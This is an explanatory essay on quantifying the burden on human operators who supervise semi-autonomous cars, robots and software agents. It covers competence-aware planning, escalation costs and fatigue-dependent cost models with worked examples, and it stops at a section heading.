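# The human cost of supervising automated systems

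## The operator's job and what it costs

Most automated systems that work outside a laboratory still need a person. A self-driving car has someone in the driver's seat or connected remotely, a drone has a pilot who can take the controls, and a program that marks exam papers has a lecturer who checks the marks. The operator is the person who monitors, approves, corrects or takes over from an automated system while it runs. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) calls many of today's sophisticated systems "at best semi-autonomous", because they run by themselves only under certain conditions and otherwise need human help to finish the task.

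Giving that help takes the operator's time and effort and may cause stress. Anyone who wants a system to call on its operator sensibly has to put a number on this burden, which is hard partly because "the cost to the operator" covers several different things. That cost is also easy to confuse with the cost of the mistakes tired people make, which much of the technical work on tired operators is about.

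### A car behind a parked truck

Most of what follows uses a traffic problem from Basich and colleagues. A self-driving car with a human driver aboard comes up behind a parked truck that blocks its lane. To get past, the car has to use the oncoming lane, but from behind the truck its sensors cannot detect whether anything is coming. The car can Stop and wait for traffic to pass or for the truck to drive off, Edge out to get a better view, or Go.

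How much of this the driver has to do depends on the level of autonomy, a mode of operation that defines the human's role. Basich and colleagues use four levels.

| Level of autonomy | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing by itself | Drives round the truck |
| Approval | Proposes a move, and makes it after a yes | Answers yes or no before each move |
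| Supervision | Chooses and makes its own moves | Watches, ready to brake, accelerate or steer |
| No supervision | Chooses and makes its own moves | Nothing, though the driver may still take over |

At the approval level, if the driver rejects a move, the car stays where it is and has to propose something else. The driver must still supervise a move after approving it. Under supervision, the driver can override the car by stopping or replacing what it is doing. The car may change level from one move to the next, which distinguishes this scheme from the better-known scale of the engineering society SAE. *ADABase* describes that scale as six levels of driving automation, from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous).

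Some levels are impractical or forbidden in certain situations. Basich and colleagues left approval out of their simulation of the truck manoeuvre, reasoning that the decisions come second by second and that prompting the driver before each one "may be impractical or even dangerous". The law might forbid the car to drive itself in a school zone, and an ethical rule might forbid it to hand control to a drowsy driver.

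*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They reserve "operator" for a user who directs everything, whereas in engineering an operator may only watch. Their approver is near the top of the scale and has much less to do than the driver who must approve every move of the car, because the agent needs approval only at certain risky or blocked steps.

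Feng and colleagues also argue that the level is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. If so, someone other than the operator usually chooses how much work the operator gets.

In the truck case, the designer is the company that builds the car and decides when it calls on the driver, who is the operator. If the car belongs to a delivery firm, that firm is the deploying organisation, because it puts the car to use, assigns the driver, and sets the hours, breaks and route. A private owner at the wheel of their own car is both deploying organisation and operator. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "work design" from organisational psychology for the content and organisation of a person's tasks and responsibilities. The deploying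 organisation controls much of this, but the designer also shapes the job through the interface.

### Time, effort and stress

The most obvious cost is time. A driver who has to watch the car creep around the truck cannot answer a message at the same time. The value of whatever the driver would have done instead is the opportunity cost of supervising, and Basich and colleagues expect the human's cost to consist of this in many cases.

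Time alone does not measure the burden on the operator, though, as their example of a left turn shows. Making the turn and watching the car make it take the driver the same few seconds. But making it means judging the gap, steering and working the pedals, while watching means only being ready to do these things.

In their simulated city driving, Basich and colleagues score the operator's effort as 10 for manual control, 2 for approval, 1 for supervision and 0 for no supervision. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the simulation run, and research on real drivers gives them only mixed support. Participants in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* rated automated driving as less mentally demanding than manual driving. But in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, Lohani, Cooper and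 colleagues (2021) measured heart rate, heart-rate variability and responses to a detection task in 71 people driving partially automated cars on real roads, and found that neither arousal nor cognitive demand differed between the two modes.

Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said that using Autopilot on the highway lowered their physical and mental workload. FSD Beta, the less finished system, raised it, because they had to watch constantly for an error that might come at the worst moment. Drivers have to supervise both systems, so these reports suggest that the level of autonomy alone does not determine how much effort supervision takes, though the interviewees were technically minded early adopters and their reports are limited evidence. A driver who expects the car to steer into the oncoming lane probably works harder at watching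 than one who has seen it pass a hundred trucks.

Kale, Rohács and Rohács (2020), in *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management*, claim that as drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers move from active control to passive monitoring, the load of carrying out the task falls and the mental load grows. The lowest possible workload is not always the best one. *Adaptive automation*, a study of drivers whose car took over the steering when they were distracted, warns that underload can accompany fatigue and lost vigilance. It also warns of "clumsy" automation, which adds supervisory work when people are already busy and relieves them when they are not. A car that drives itself down an empty road and prompts its driver when it reaches the truck would fit that description fairly well.

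Stress is separate from time and effort. Suppose other cars have queued up behind the one waiting for a gap. The driver waits no longer than before and has no more to do, but other people are now watching. Basich and colleagues use the social pressure from such a queue to explain why a driver might override a perfectly safe decision to wait. A planner that models only waiting time and pedal movements could not account for that override.

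Oversight at a desk has its own strains. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists two exercises with 41 student answers each, all marked by an AI system, and 20 minutes to check all the marks, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were short workshops rather than the participants' actual jobs, so they cannot show how such work feels after a month. They do show that a person can dislike a supervising task because it seems futile, rather than because it is long or difficult.

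### States, actions, costs and policies

To weigh the burden on the driver against the car's progress, a planner needs a formal description of the problem, usually a Markov decision process.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the truck simulation, a state records how far along the car is, where the oncoming vehicle is (which may be unknown), and whether that vehicle has given way. An action is something the car can do in a state, here Stop, Edge or Go. Each action has a cost and leads to a next state, often only with some probability. In the simulation, every action has a cost of 1, and a crash has a much higher cost. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. One policy for passing the truck is roughly "Edge while the lane is out of sight, Go when it is clear, Stop when something is coming."

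The planner compares policies by the total cost it can expect from each. Write V(s) for the expected cost of getting from state s to the goal. Then

V(s) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

where a is the action that the policy gives for s, C(s, a) is the cost of taking it, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to the state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: the expected cost from here is the cost of this step plus the average cost of going on from wherever the step leads. The best policy is the one that makes this as small as possible.

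A small calculation shows the formula at work. Once the car can see the oncoming lane, Edge moves it forward one place with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it was. If x is the expected cost of gaining one place, then x = 1 + 0.5x, so x = 2. Go gains the place for certain at a cost of 1. With a clear road, then, Go is half the price. With a vehicle coming it risks the price of a crash, and the better policy is different. (Many authors speak of rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise. The mathematics is the same with the sign turned round.)

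The word "Markov" stands for the assumption that what happens next, and what it costs, depends only on the present state and the action. This seems harmless for the mechanics of overtaking, since a car halfway past a truck is in the same position whether it waited ten seconds or two minutes. It is much less harmless for the driver, because the three entries above do not record how often the driver has already taken the wheel that day, so the tenth time must cost exactly what the first did. A modeller can keep the assumption and change the description by adding an entry for the driver's condition, but it is not obvious what that entry should stand for.

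### Burden on the person, loss of accuracy

Suppose the driver works for the delivery firm and is tired by late afternoon, having steered round fifteen parked trucks. Their tiredness matters for two different reasons. The sixteenth truck will be harder on them than the first was, and they may misjudge the gap.

*Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, builds the second reason into its model. A drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places, and a human and an autopilot share the controls. An alert human gets a good picture with probability 0.9, the autopilot with 0.6 and a tired human with 0.3. Each retake adds a penalty of 20 units, which stand for petrol. If nobody's condition changes in the meantime, retakes at one place add about 2 units on average with the alert human, 13 with the autopilot and 47 with the tired human, so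 the system should use the human first and the autopilot later. But the model counts fatigue only as petrol burnt on bad photographs. It doesn't count the operator's effort, so it would treat an operator who kept up the 0.9 through strain the same as one who was well rested.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make the same choice in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system sends each case in a series either to a classifier or to a human expert, whose accuracy eventually falls as cases pile up. They cite the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals the longer someone keeps watch. The system earns a reward only for correct answers. An upper and a lower limit on the expert's share of the cases together determine how the work is divided, and neither limit depends on how the work feels to the expert.

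Basich and colleagues take the opposite approach. In their truck simulation, the driver incurs a cost of 10 for taking the wheel but always gets past the truck safely, so the work is a burden but never a risk. Costen and colleagues object to this assumption in an earlier paper from the same group, because if the human driver is always perfect, the system can hand over control whenever safety is in doubt, and it will do so even where the machine would have driven better. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the simulations than to the general framework, which has a separate term for what happens after the human takes control and could in principle account for human errors.

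The two measures may not rise and fall together, so a model of one may not work for the other. *Understanding the interplay between mild traumatic brain injury and cognitive fatigue* describes a taxonomy by Kluger, Krupp and Enoka that uses "fatigue" for what a person feels and "fatigability" for a measurable decline in performance, and treats the two as distinct and potentially independent.

Experiments support this, at least over sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. In *Exploring associations of perceived mental fatigue and perceived energy with gait characteristics*, Klotzbier and Schott (2026) had forty healthy young adults respond to letters on a screen for about 40 minutes. The participants felt more mentally tired afterwards, but their reaction times had improved. Accuracy rose in the harder version of the task, which required remembering the letter from two steps back, but fell in the easier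 version, which only required picking out a single letter and is more like watching a machine. Practice may also have hidden some decline. In a similar experiment, *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, speed and accuracy held steady through 32 minutes of a demanding task while the feeling of fatigue grew, and it had still not returned to its starting level 20 minutes after the task ended.

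The psychologist Robert Hockey's model offers a common explanation for why people can feel tired while their performance holds steady: they try harder, and the feeling of fatigue reflects the extra effort. *An Electromyographic Analysis of the Effects of Cognitive Fatigue* uses the model to explain a result of this kind. If the model is right, steady output is poor evidence that an operator is fine, because the operator may be working harder to maintain it. Performance can also decline without a matching increase in felt fatigue. In Parkinson's disease, one study found declines in movement that did not significantly correlate with how tired the patients felt.

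The choice of model affects when the driver with fifteen trucks behind them has to take the wheel. A planner that counts only errors will keep handing over the wheel until the driver's overtaking gets worse, or until shortly before then if it can predict the decline. A planner that counts only burden may stop much earlier, but it would also leave the wheel with a driver who feels fresh and has stopped noticing oncoming cars. A designer can include both, but must then decide how much driver fatigue is as bad as one botched overtaking, and the driver may well disagree.

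## A planning model that counts the operator's cost

Basich and colleagues call their planner a competence-aware system. In each situation it picks a move and a level of autonomy for it, and it counts the driver's burden as part of the trip's cost. The planner combines three smaller models, which describe the road, the levels of autonomy the car may use, and how the driver responds.

### The road, the rules and the driver

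The domain model is a Markov decision process like the one above, with a start state (stuck behind the truck) and a goal state (past it). It doesn't include the driver, so a planner using it alone would find the lowest-cost way around the truck for an empty car.

The autonomy model adds the levels of autonomy. Its central part, the autonomy profile κ, lists which levels the car may use for each action in each state. In the truck simulation, κ at first permits only manual control and supervision, so the driver is always ready to step in. Some limits in κ are permanent, such as a ban on self-driving in snow that confuses the sensors. Others are tentative. A designer might start by requiring approval for any move the car makes without a view of the oncoming lane, and later let it edge out unsupervised if the risk turns out to be acceptable. Designers have to write κ, and the driver has to catch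 more when they do less of that work.

The feedback model describes the driver, who can approve a move, refuse it, override it or do nothing. The feedback profile, λ, gives the probability of each response for a given state, action and level. These probabilities also depend on the level the car has just been using, because a driver who is already watching knows better what the car is doing and may be less likely to brake. Another function, τ, gives the states the car is likely to end up in if the driver takes over.

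From these the planner can work out where a move leads at each level. Under supervision, the probability of reaching a state s′ is

λ(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′)

where T describes how the car moves when nobody interferes. At the approval level, the car makes its move with the probability of a yes and stays where it is with the probability of a no. Under manual control, only τ matters.

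This lets the planner allow for an override before it happens. If the driver nearly always grabs the wheel when the car edges out in heavy rain, asking them to supervise means they watch for a tense second and then drive manually anyway. It may be better for everyone if the car hands over control at once.

### Three costs and one weight

Each move has three costs. C is the cost of the task itself, as in the formula for V(s). μ is the added cost of operating at a particular level. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that has to wait until a remote operator is free. The human cost function, ρ, gives the cost to the driver.

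Both μ and ρ can depend on the previous level as well as the new one, so a designer can add a small penalty for every change of level. The only history ρ includes is the previous level, but Basich and colleagues accept that a real driver's cost depends on more history than that.

To settle on one policy, the planner has to turn the three costs into a single number, a step known as scalarisation. The common method is a weighted sum. If the task and the level both have a weight of 1, the total is

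C + μ + w × ρ

where w is the weight on the human's cost. With w = 0 the driver's help is free. With w = 5, one unit of burden on the driver counts as much as five units of delay.

The size of w means little without the scale of ρ. If a designer doubles every value of ρ and halves w, all the totals stay the same. So a designer who assigns 10 to manual control and 1 to a move of the car has already largely decided how much the driver matters.

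### An invented example

The best level can depend on the weight. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, with a delivery robot as one test case. In that version an approved action goes ahead unsupervised, whereas in the later version the human must also supervise it. The example below uses the earlier rule, with invented numbers.

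A delivery robot has stopped at a road crossing, and its operator, in an office, can see through its camera. At the approval level, the robot sends a request and the operator looks and answers. If the operator approves, the robot crosses by itself. Each request adds a delay cost of 2 (C and μ together) and an operator cost of 2. The operator refuses 20% of requests, and after a refusal the robot sends another, with the same chance of refusal. At the supervision level, the robot sets off at once, with a delay cost of 1, but the operator has to watch the whole crossing, which adds an operator cost of 3.4.

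If n is the expected number of requests, then n = 1 + 0.2n, so n = 1.25.

| Level | Delay | Cost to the operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 | 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 + 2.5w |
| Supervision | 1 | 3.4 | 1 + 3.4w |

Asking for approval has a lower total cost (2.5 + 2.5w) than crossing under supervision (1 + 3.4w) when w is above 1.5/0.9, or about 1.67. At w = 1, the robot should cross under supervision, at a cost of 4.4 rather than 5. At w = 2, it should ask for approval, at a cost of 7.5 rather than 7.8.

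This threshold depends heavily on the refusal rate. If the operator refused only 10% of requests, approval would be the better choice for any w above about 1.04. If they refused 40%, it would be better only for w above 35, a value that w never reaches in practice. A planner with a poor estimate of λ can therefore choose the wrong level even if it knows the operator's costs exactly.

The example also assumes, optimistically, that the answers to repeated requests are independent. An operator who says no because a van blocks the view will say no again until the van leaves. Basich and colleagues prove that if approval is the only level and the operator never gives it, no policy reaches the goal. Including a level such as manual control, which takes some effort from the operator but always completes the task, removes the problem.

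### What "competence" means here

Basich and colleagues define the competence of the system, for a given action in a given state, as the least-cost level of autonomy given the human's true feedback. In symbols,

competence(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l)

where q is the expected total cost of taking the action at level l now and following the best policy afterwards, calculated with the response probabilities the human really has rather than the system's estimate of them.

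Competence normally means what someone or something can do, but here it means which division of labour has the lowest cost in the model. The robot at the crossing has a competence of "supervision" if w is 1 and "approval" if w is 2, though its sensors, software and the road are the same in both cases. Basich and colleagues also point out that the system is only as competent as the human believes it to be, so an operator who distrusts a good robot and keeps stopping it lowers its competence.

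They defend the definition by saying that it avoids an arbitrary cut-off, such as calling a robot competent once it succeeds 95% of the time. That is an advantage, but the definition replaces the cut-off with w and ρ, which somebody also has to choose.

### Learning the operator's responses

A new system does not have the true λ. It starts with a guess, often that all responses are equally likely, and corrects it each time the operator approves, refuses, overrides or lets a move pass. To find out whether a higher level would have a lower cost, the system has to try that level. Letting a car do this without approval would be dangerous, so the system needs a human's approval before it adds a level to κ, and it may only add a level adjacent to one already in κ. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

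They prove that such a system will eventually use the least-cost level everywhere if three conditions hold. It must keep encountering every combination of state and action. A chain of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the human, must lead from the initial κ to the best level. The human's responses must come from a fixed probability distribution.

The last condition looks doubtful because people get used to a machine. Basich and colleagues reply that responses will settle once the human has watched the system for long enough, as long as the system's abilities stay fixed. This accounts for growing familiarity, but the responses of an operator who is fresh every morning and tired every afternoon never settle. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation on the same model, extends it to several operators whose states change at random, and keeps the guarantees.

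A more basic limit is that the system learns only λ, how the operator responds, and takes ρ, the cost of supervision, as given. If the designer sets ρ to 1 and its true value is 6, the theorem still guarantees that the system will converge, but to the wrong level.

A system can also converge on poor behavior if its description of the world leaves out what the operator looks at. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, gave a simulated robot information about the traffic at a crossing and whether a door was open. The simulated human also considered visibility at the crossing, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Without those features, the human's sensible answers looked partly random to the robot. On a repeated delivery task, the robot used the best level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited. A version that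 could add the features missing from the designer's model did far better and needed over 100 fewer responses from the human.

### The simulations

In the 2020 simulations by Basich and colleagues, the delivery robot travelled across a campus with road crossings and coloured doors. Some crossings had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. A door's colour showed whether the robot could open it, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot could learn their meaning only from the human's responses. At crossings and doors, κ initially permitted manual control and approval.

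In one experiment, the robot repeated the same delivery. After about 150 episodes and 275 feedback signals, it used the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach, and in about 90% of all states. In the other experiment, the start and destination changed at random. The robot needed about 375 signals to come close to the best level everywhere, which it did by about episode 450. The results are averages over ten runs.

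For the repeated delivery, Basich and colleagues also report the share of actions the robot took at each level.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| No supervision | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot asks about nearly half its actions at the start and none by the end, but the operator's burden may rise before it falls. Basich and colleagues give no values of ρ for this robot, but the effort scores from their later city-driving simulation (10, 2, 1 and 0, from the top row down) allow a rough estimate. On those scores, the operator's average effort per action is about 2.2 in the first episode, 3.3 in episode 25, 1.8 in episode 100 and 1.3 in episode 150. The effort that remains at the end is all manual work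 on cases the robot cannot handle.

Basich and colleagues argue that a few hundred signals is not onerous, since most come early and all arise from help the human would be giving anyway. Collecting the data does seem to add no work. But the number of signals is a weak measure of burden, because a tap on a screen counts the same as a sudden grab at the controls. It can also leave out the work of watching. The later truck simulation needed slightly more than 100 signals, all of them overrides, so a driver who followed every move closely and never intervened would have added nothing to the count.

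In the city-driving simulation, which uses a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, the system learned to change its route as well as its level of autonomy. Basich and colleagues found that it came to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help from the human. A planner that counts the driver's effort will take a detour to reduce it, which a planner based on C alone would not do.

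Rules stood in for the human operators in all of these simulations. In the truck simulation, for instance, the rule overrides Go whenever the oncoming lane is out of sight, and a variant called "Cautious" also takes over whenever it snows. The values of ρ were also assumptions. The results show that the learning method works when people behave roughly as modeled, but they cannot show whether an operator would find the final arrangement less tiring.

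They also leave the trade-off at the crossing untested. Basich and colleagues note that in their later simulations, once the system has a perfect model of the feedback, neither approval nor supervision is the best level. The simulated human either objects to an action, in which case manual control is best, or accepts it, in which case the car may as well act alone. Approval and supervision are useful only for learning. The exact penalty for a minute of supervision therefore probably makes little difference to the level such a system settles on, though it could make a large difference if the operator sometimes accepted an action and sometimes objected to it.

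The later paper includes some data from real people. Two safety drivers rode in a prototype car, and Basich and colleagues compared their overrides with eleven features of the situation. One feature had a correlation of 0.29 with a certain kind of override for one driver and −0.04 for the other. The researchers conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. These data show when drivers intervene and do not measure what it costs them, but if two trained drivers differ this much in λ, it would be surprising if they had the same ρ.

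### A fixed price per escalation

Software agents in offices raise the same problem in a simpler form: the agent either handles a decision or passes it to a person, which is called an escalation. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, charge a fixed price for each one. If a decision by the agent costs c_A and an escalated decision costs c_H, the expected cost of a case is

c_A × (expected decisions) + (c_H − c_A) × (expected escalations)

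The model also includes a penalty for every wrong decision the agent makes alone. If the agent is right with probability p and the penalty is P, escalation has the lower expected cost when p is below 1 − (c_H − c_A)/P. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for language models, weighing the labour cost of the human's time and effort against the cost of an error. If the labour costs 1 and an error costs 10, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 90%.

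Pal and Bhattacharya apply their formula to the purchasing records of a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Their simulated agent takes whichever next step was most common in the past. It escalates if it has too few precedents, the precedents disagree too much, or too much money is involved. They built it from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. With a strict limit on disagreement, humans handled 3.02 decisions per case and 55.6% of cases went through without an error. With a looser limit, humans handled 1.90 decisions per case and the error-free share fell to 45.2%.

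The strict limit adds 1.12 escalations per case and prevents errors in about 10 of every 100 cases. If the penalty applies to each botched case rather than each wrong step, the strict limit is worthwhile when a botched case costs more than about eleven times the added cost of an escalation. That ratio is only a rough indication, because the test counts every escalated decision as correct and counts the agent as correct only when it does what the company did at the time.

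A fixed price per escalation accounts for the volume of work fairly well. A manager deciding how many clerks to hire can get a reasonable first estimate by multiplying the number of escalations by an average cost. The wage bill also gives c_H a firm basis that ρ lacks.

The formula leaves out how the work changes as the agent takes over more of it. When Pal and Bhattacharya relaxed the limit, most of the decisions that moved from people to the agent were routine, such as creating an order or recording an invoice. Changes to prices and approvals, where past practice varied most, were the most likely to stay with people. One such relaxation reduced escalations by a quarter, from 3.02 to 2.26 per case. The clerks' effort presumably fell by less, because the remaining escalations were harder on average. With a constant c_H, the formula would count the full quarter as a saving.

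With a fixed cost per escalation, an hour of supervision in which the operator is never needed also adds nothing to the total, while the competence-aware system can assign a cost to every moment of it. In principle, ρ can also vary with the state, so that it is higher at a busy crossing than at a quiet one. The contrast is weaker in practice because Basich and colleagues used one fixed value per level in their simulations.

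*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one human, and argues for penalizing each question according to the attention it consumes. In its model, agents search more and ask less when the human's attention is scarce. With a fixed penalty, an agent would ask just as readily with ten questions in the queue as with none. The paper also finds that how often agents ask is a poor guide to how well they use a person's attention. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since resolved makes the best agents ask more often and still lowers the total cost.

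### Who should set the weight

Planning can begin before anyone chooses w. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes cases where the weights are known in advance from cases where they are not. When they are unknown, a planner can keep only the policies that are best for some value of w and let someone choose among them. At the robot's crossing, this would remove an option with a delay cost of 3 and an operator cost of 3, because approval is better on both. Approval and supervision would remain, and the people concerned would need to decide only whether w is above or below 1.67, which is much easier than choosing an exact value.

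A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the operator could watch only the first half of the crossing, for a delay of 1.8 and a cost of 3 to the operator. This beats supervision only if w is above 2, and beats approval only if w is below 1.4, so no value of w selects it. Yet a firm that wanted the quickest crossing with an operator cost of at most 3 would choose it. Basich and colleagues say that their model could be adapted to such constraints, but that the properties they prove for the weighted version might not hold.

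*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) argues that an agent should always aim to maximise the user's utility. By that standard, someone driving their own car should choose w, because they bear both the delay and the effort, and they may well want a different w when late for work. The standard doesn't settle who should choose at a delivery firm, where the firm gains from speed and the driver bears the effort. The firm has a reason to set w low, while a driver with sole control has a reason to set it high and let the customers wait. The designer has less at stake in speed or effort, but usually sets the default and may never meet the people it affects.

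It helps to separate ρ, how hard the work is for the operator, from w, how much delay the firm should accept to spare the operator. ρ is a matter of fact that the operator is best placed to judge, though they can be wrong. Because w is a matter of fairness between the operator and the firm, it seems wrong for either to set it alone. The designer's job would then be to make w a visible setting and show what changes at each value. Limits that no one should be able to trade away, such as the rule against handing the wheel to a drowsy driver, belong in κ, where a low w cannot override them.

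## Why fatigue and frustration make the cost depend on history

The human cost function ρ includes no history beyond the previous level of autonomy. Basich and colleagues give two cases in which the real cost to a driver of the next request also depends on what happened several steps earlier. Drivers become fatigued when they have repeatedly had to take manual control, and they become frustrated when the car has long been switching back and forth between levels, because the demands on them keep changing.

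### Two drivers behind the same truck

Suppose two delivery drivers are behind identical parked trucks and have the same view of the road. Both drove the last step by hand and must drive the next one by hand too, but one has been driving manually for six steps and the other for only one. The state, the action, the new level and the previous level all match, so ρ assigns both drivers the same cost, even though the driver on their seventh step is probably finding it harder.

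Frustration can be separated from fatigue by comparing two drivers who do the same amount of work. Over six steps, one car asks its driver to supervise three steps in a row and then drives three steps unsupervised. Another car alternates between the two levels. Both drivers have supervised three steps, and both cars end up unsupervised. If the next step needs supervision, the model can add a penalty for the change of level, but the penalty will be the same in both cars, even though this is the first driver's second change and the other driver's sixth.

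The usual way of finding the best policy fails when costs depend on history, because the formula for V(s) gives each state a single expected cost. If two histories lead to the same state but different costs lie ahead, no single number is right for both. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove explain in *Rewarding Behaviors* that standard planning methods work only if future costs depend on the current state alone. A planner could choose actions based on the whole history instead, but the number of possible histories grows very fast. Even if histories differ only in whether the driver helps at each step, there are more than a million of them after twenty steps.

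### Three requests, with and without rests

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Let f be the load on an operator, starting at 0. Half of the load wears off at each step, and each act of help adds 1:

f(t+1) = 0.5 × f(t) + 1 if the operator helps at step t

f(t+1) = 0.5 × f(t) if they do not

The cost to the operator of each act of help is 1 + 0.5 × f(t), so it is 1 for a rested operator and higher for a fatigued one. The table compares three requests in a row with three requests that have a rest step between them.

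| Step | Load, in a row | Cost, in a row | Load, with rests | Cost, with rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | (rest) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | (rest) | 1.25 | (rest) |
| 5 | 0.875 | (rest) | 0.625 | 1.3125 |
| Total | | 4.25 | | about 3.56 |

The operator does the same three jobs in both schedules, but the rests lower the cost by about 0.69, or 16%. A planner that assigns a fixed cost to each request calculates the same total for both schedules, so delaying work to let the operator rest would not lower its total.

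Basich and colleagues use the previous level as what they call a coarse approximation of the history. In this example, a request has a cost of 1 after a step without help and 1.5 after a step with help. The three requests in a row then total 4 and the spaced ones total 3, so the planner can at least distinguish the schedules. But it assigns the same cost to the second and third consecutive requests, although the third is harder.

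The planner also treats one rest step as a full recovery, so it estimates that the rests save 1 instead of 0.69. Suppose that the operator's cost has a weight of 1 and each rest step holds the car up at a cost of 0.4. The planner will insert both rests because their combined cost of 0.8 is less than the estimated saving, but it is more than the actual saving, so the true total will go up. On a long run of requests, the planner underestimates the cost. Ten requests in a row cost the operator 18.0, but the planner calculates 14.5. Raising the 1.5 would improve the estimate for long runs but exaggerate the value of a single rest even further, so no value corrects both errors.

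Resting the operator between requests may also frustrate them. The spaced schedule changes level four times in five steps, while three requests in a row followed by two rests need only one change. If each change adds more than about 0.23 to the human cost, the three extra changes outweigh the saving. A planner that tracked fatigue but ignored frustration would therefore tend to choose the switching back and forth that Basich and colleagues warn about.

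### Putting the history into the state

"Non-Markovian" sounds like a fact about people, but it describes the relation between a process and the state someone has chosen for it. The load example is non-Markovian if the state records only the road. Add f to the state and it becomes Markovian, with nothing changed about the operator. Leaving out μ and the levels to keep it short, the planner's formula is now

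V(s, f) = C(s, a) + w × ρ(s, a, f) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′, f′)

where f′ is the load at the next step, which depends only on f and on whether the action a calls for help. Everything on the right-hand side follows from the present state and the action. Adding a variable in this way is called state augmentation, and a variable that carries the relevant history of the operator is an operator state.

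The new variable also changes which requests are worth making. Suppose a car could manage an awkward move alone at an expected cost of 1.2, or ask its rested driver at a cost of 1, and that it will need the driver for the next move either way. If the cost of a request were fixed, the car should ask. But asking now adds 1 to the load and 0.5 to the cost of the next request, so the total cost of asking is 1.5, and the car should make the awkward move alone. A planner can account for the effect on the later request only if its state includes the load.

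Bacchus and colleagues observe that a rich enough state can encode any reward that depends on history, and that the hard part is deciding how much history to include. Recording all of it would make any process Markovian, but no state would ever occur twice, so a system that learns from repeated experience of the same state, as the competence-aware system does, would learn nothing.

### Counters and loads that wear off

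The simplest operator state is the number of times the operator has helped since the shift began, which the system already logs. Costen and colleagues describe a drone planner from 2016 that works this way, with the operator alert for a fixed number of steps and tired from then on. They object that it is unrealistic to assume everyone tires after the same number of steps. This count also doesn't account for rest. An operator who comes back from an hour's lunch has the same count as before unless the designer adds a rule for resetting it, and the designer then has to decide how much of the count a ten-minute break resets.

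A load that decays avoids the need for such a rule. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, use one in a model of tasks waiting for a single human operator. The operator's state x is a number between 0 and 1 that changes according to

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

where b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while they are idle. (This τ is a length of time and has nothing to do with the takeover function in the competence-aware system.) Work pushes x towards 1, and rest lets it sink towards 0. A large τ means that both happen slowly. The load f in the example above is the same thing in discrete steps: if each step lasts about 0.69τ, then f is exactly 2x.

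The time an operator needs for a task, S(x), depends on the value of x when they start it. Savla and Frazzoli allow S to be U-shaped, so that an operator is slow with too little to do as well as with too much, and they report finding this shape in one of their earlier experiments. For such an operator, a cost that only rises with load, such as 1 + 0.5f, would be wrong at low loads.

They then ask how quickly tasks can arrive before the queue grows without limit. They propose a threshold policy, which gives the operator a new task only when x is at or below a set value and otherwise makes the task wait, even if the operator is free. They prove that no other policy can sustain a higher arrival rate, provided that the operator slows down steeply enough at high load.

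Resting an operator between tasks can increase output as well as comfort. A hypothetical operator with τ = 10 minutes and S(x) = 2 + 8x² needs 2 minutes for a task when fully rested and 10 minutes when they have been working without a break. Without breaks, they finish 6 tasks an hour. If the system holds each task back until x has fallen to about 0.43, a task takes about 3.5 minutes and the rest after it about 3.3, so they finish nearly 9 tasks an hour.

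This result holds only if tasks can wait. An operator who checks a drone's photographs can look at the next one three minutes later, but a driver cannot postpone an emergency stop. Savla and Frazzoli also assume identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and they describe the model as only "loosely inspired" by human operators. Their x depends entirely on when the operator worked, so someone who slept for only three hours starts the shift at x = 0 like everyone else.

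### Rules about the past

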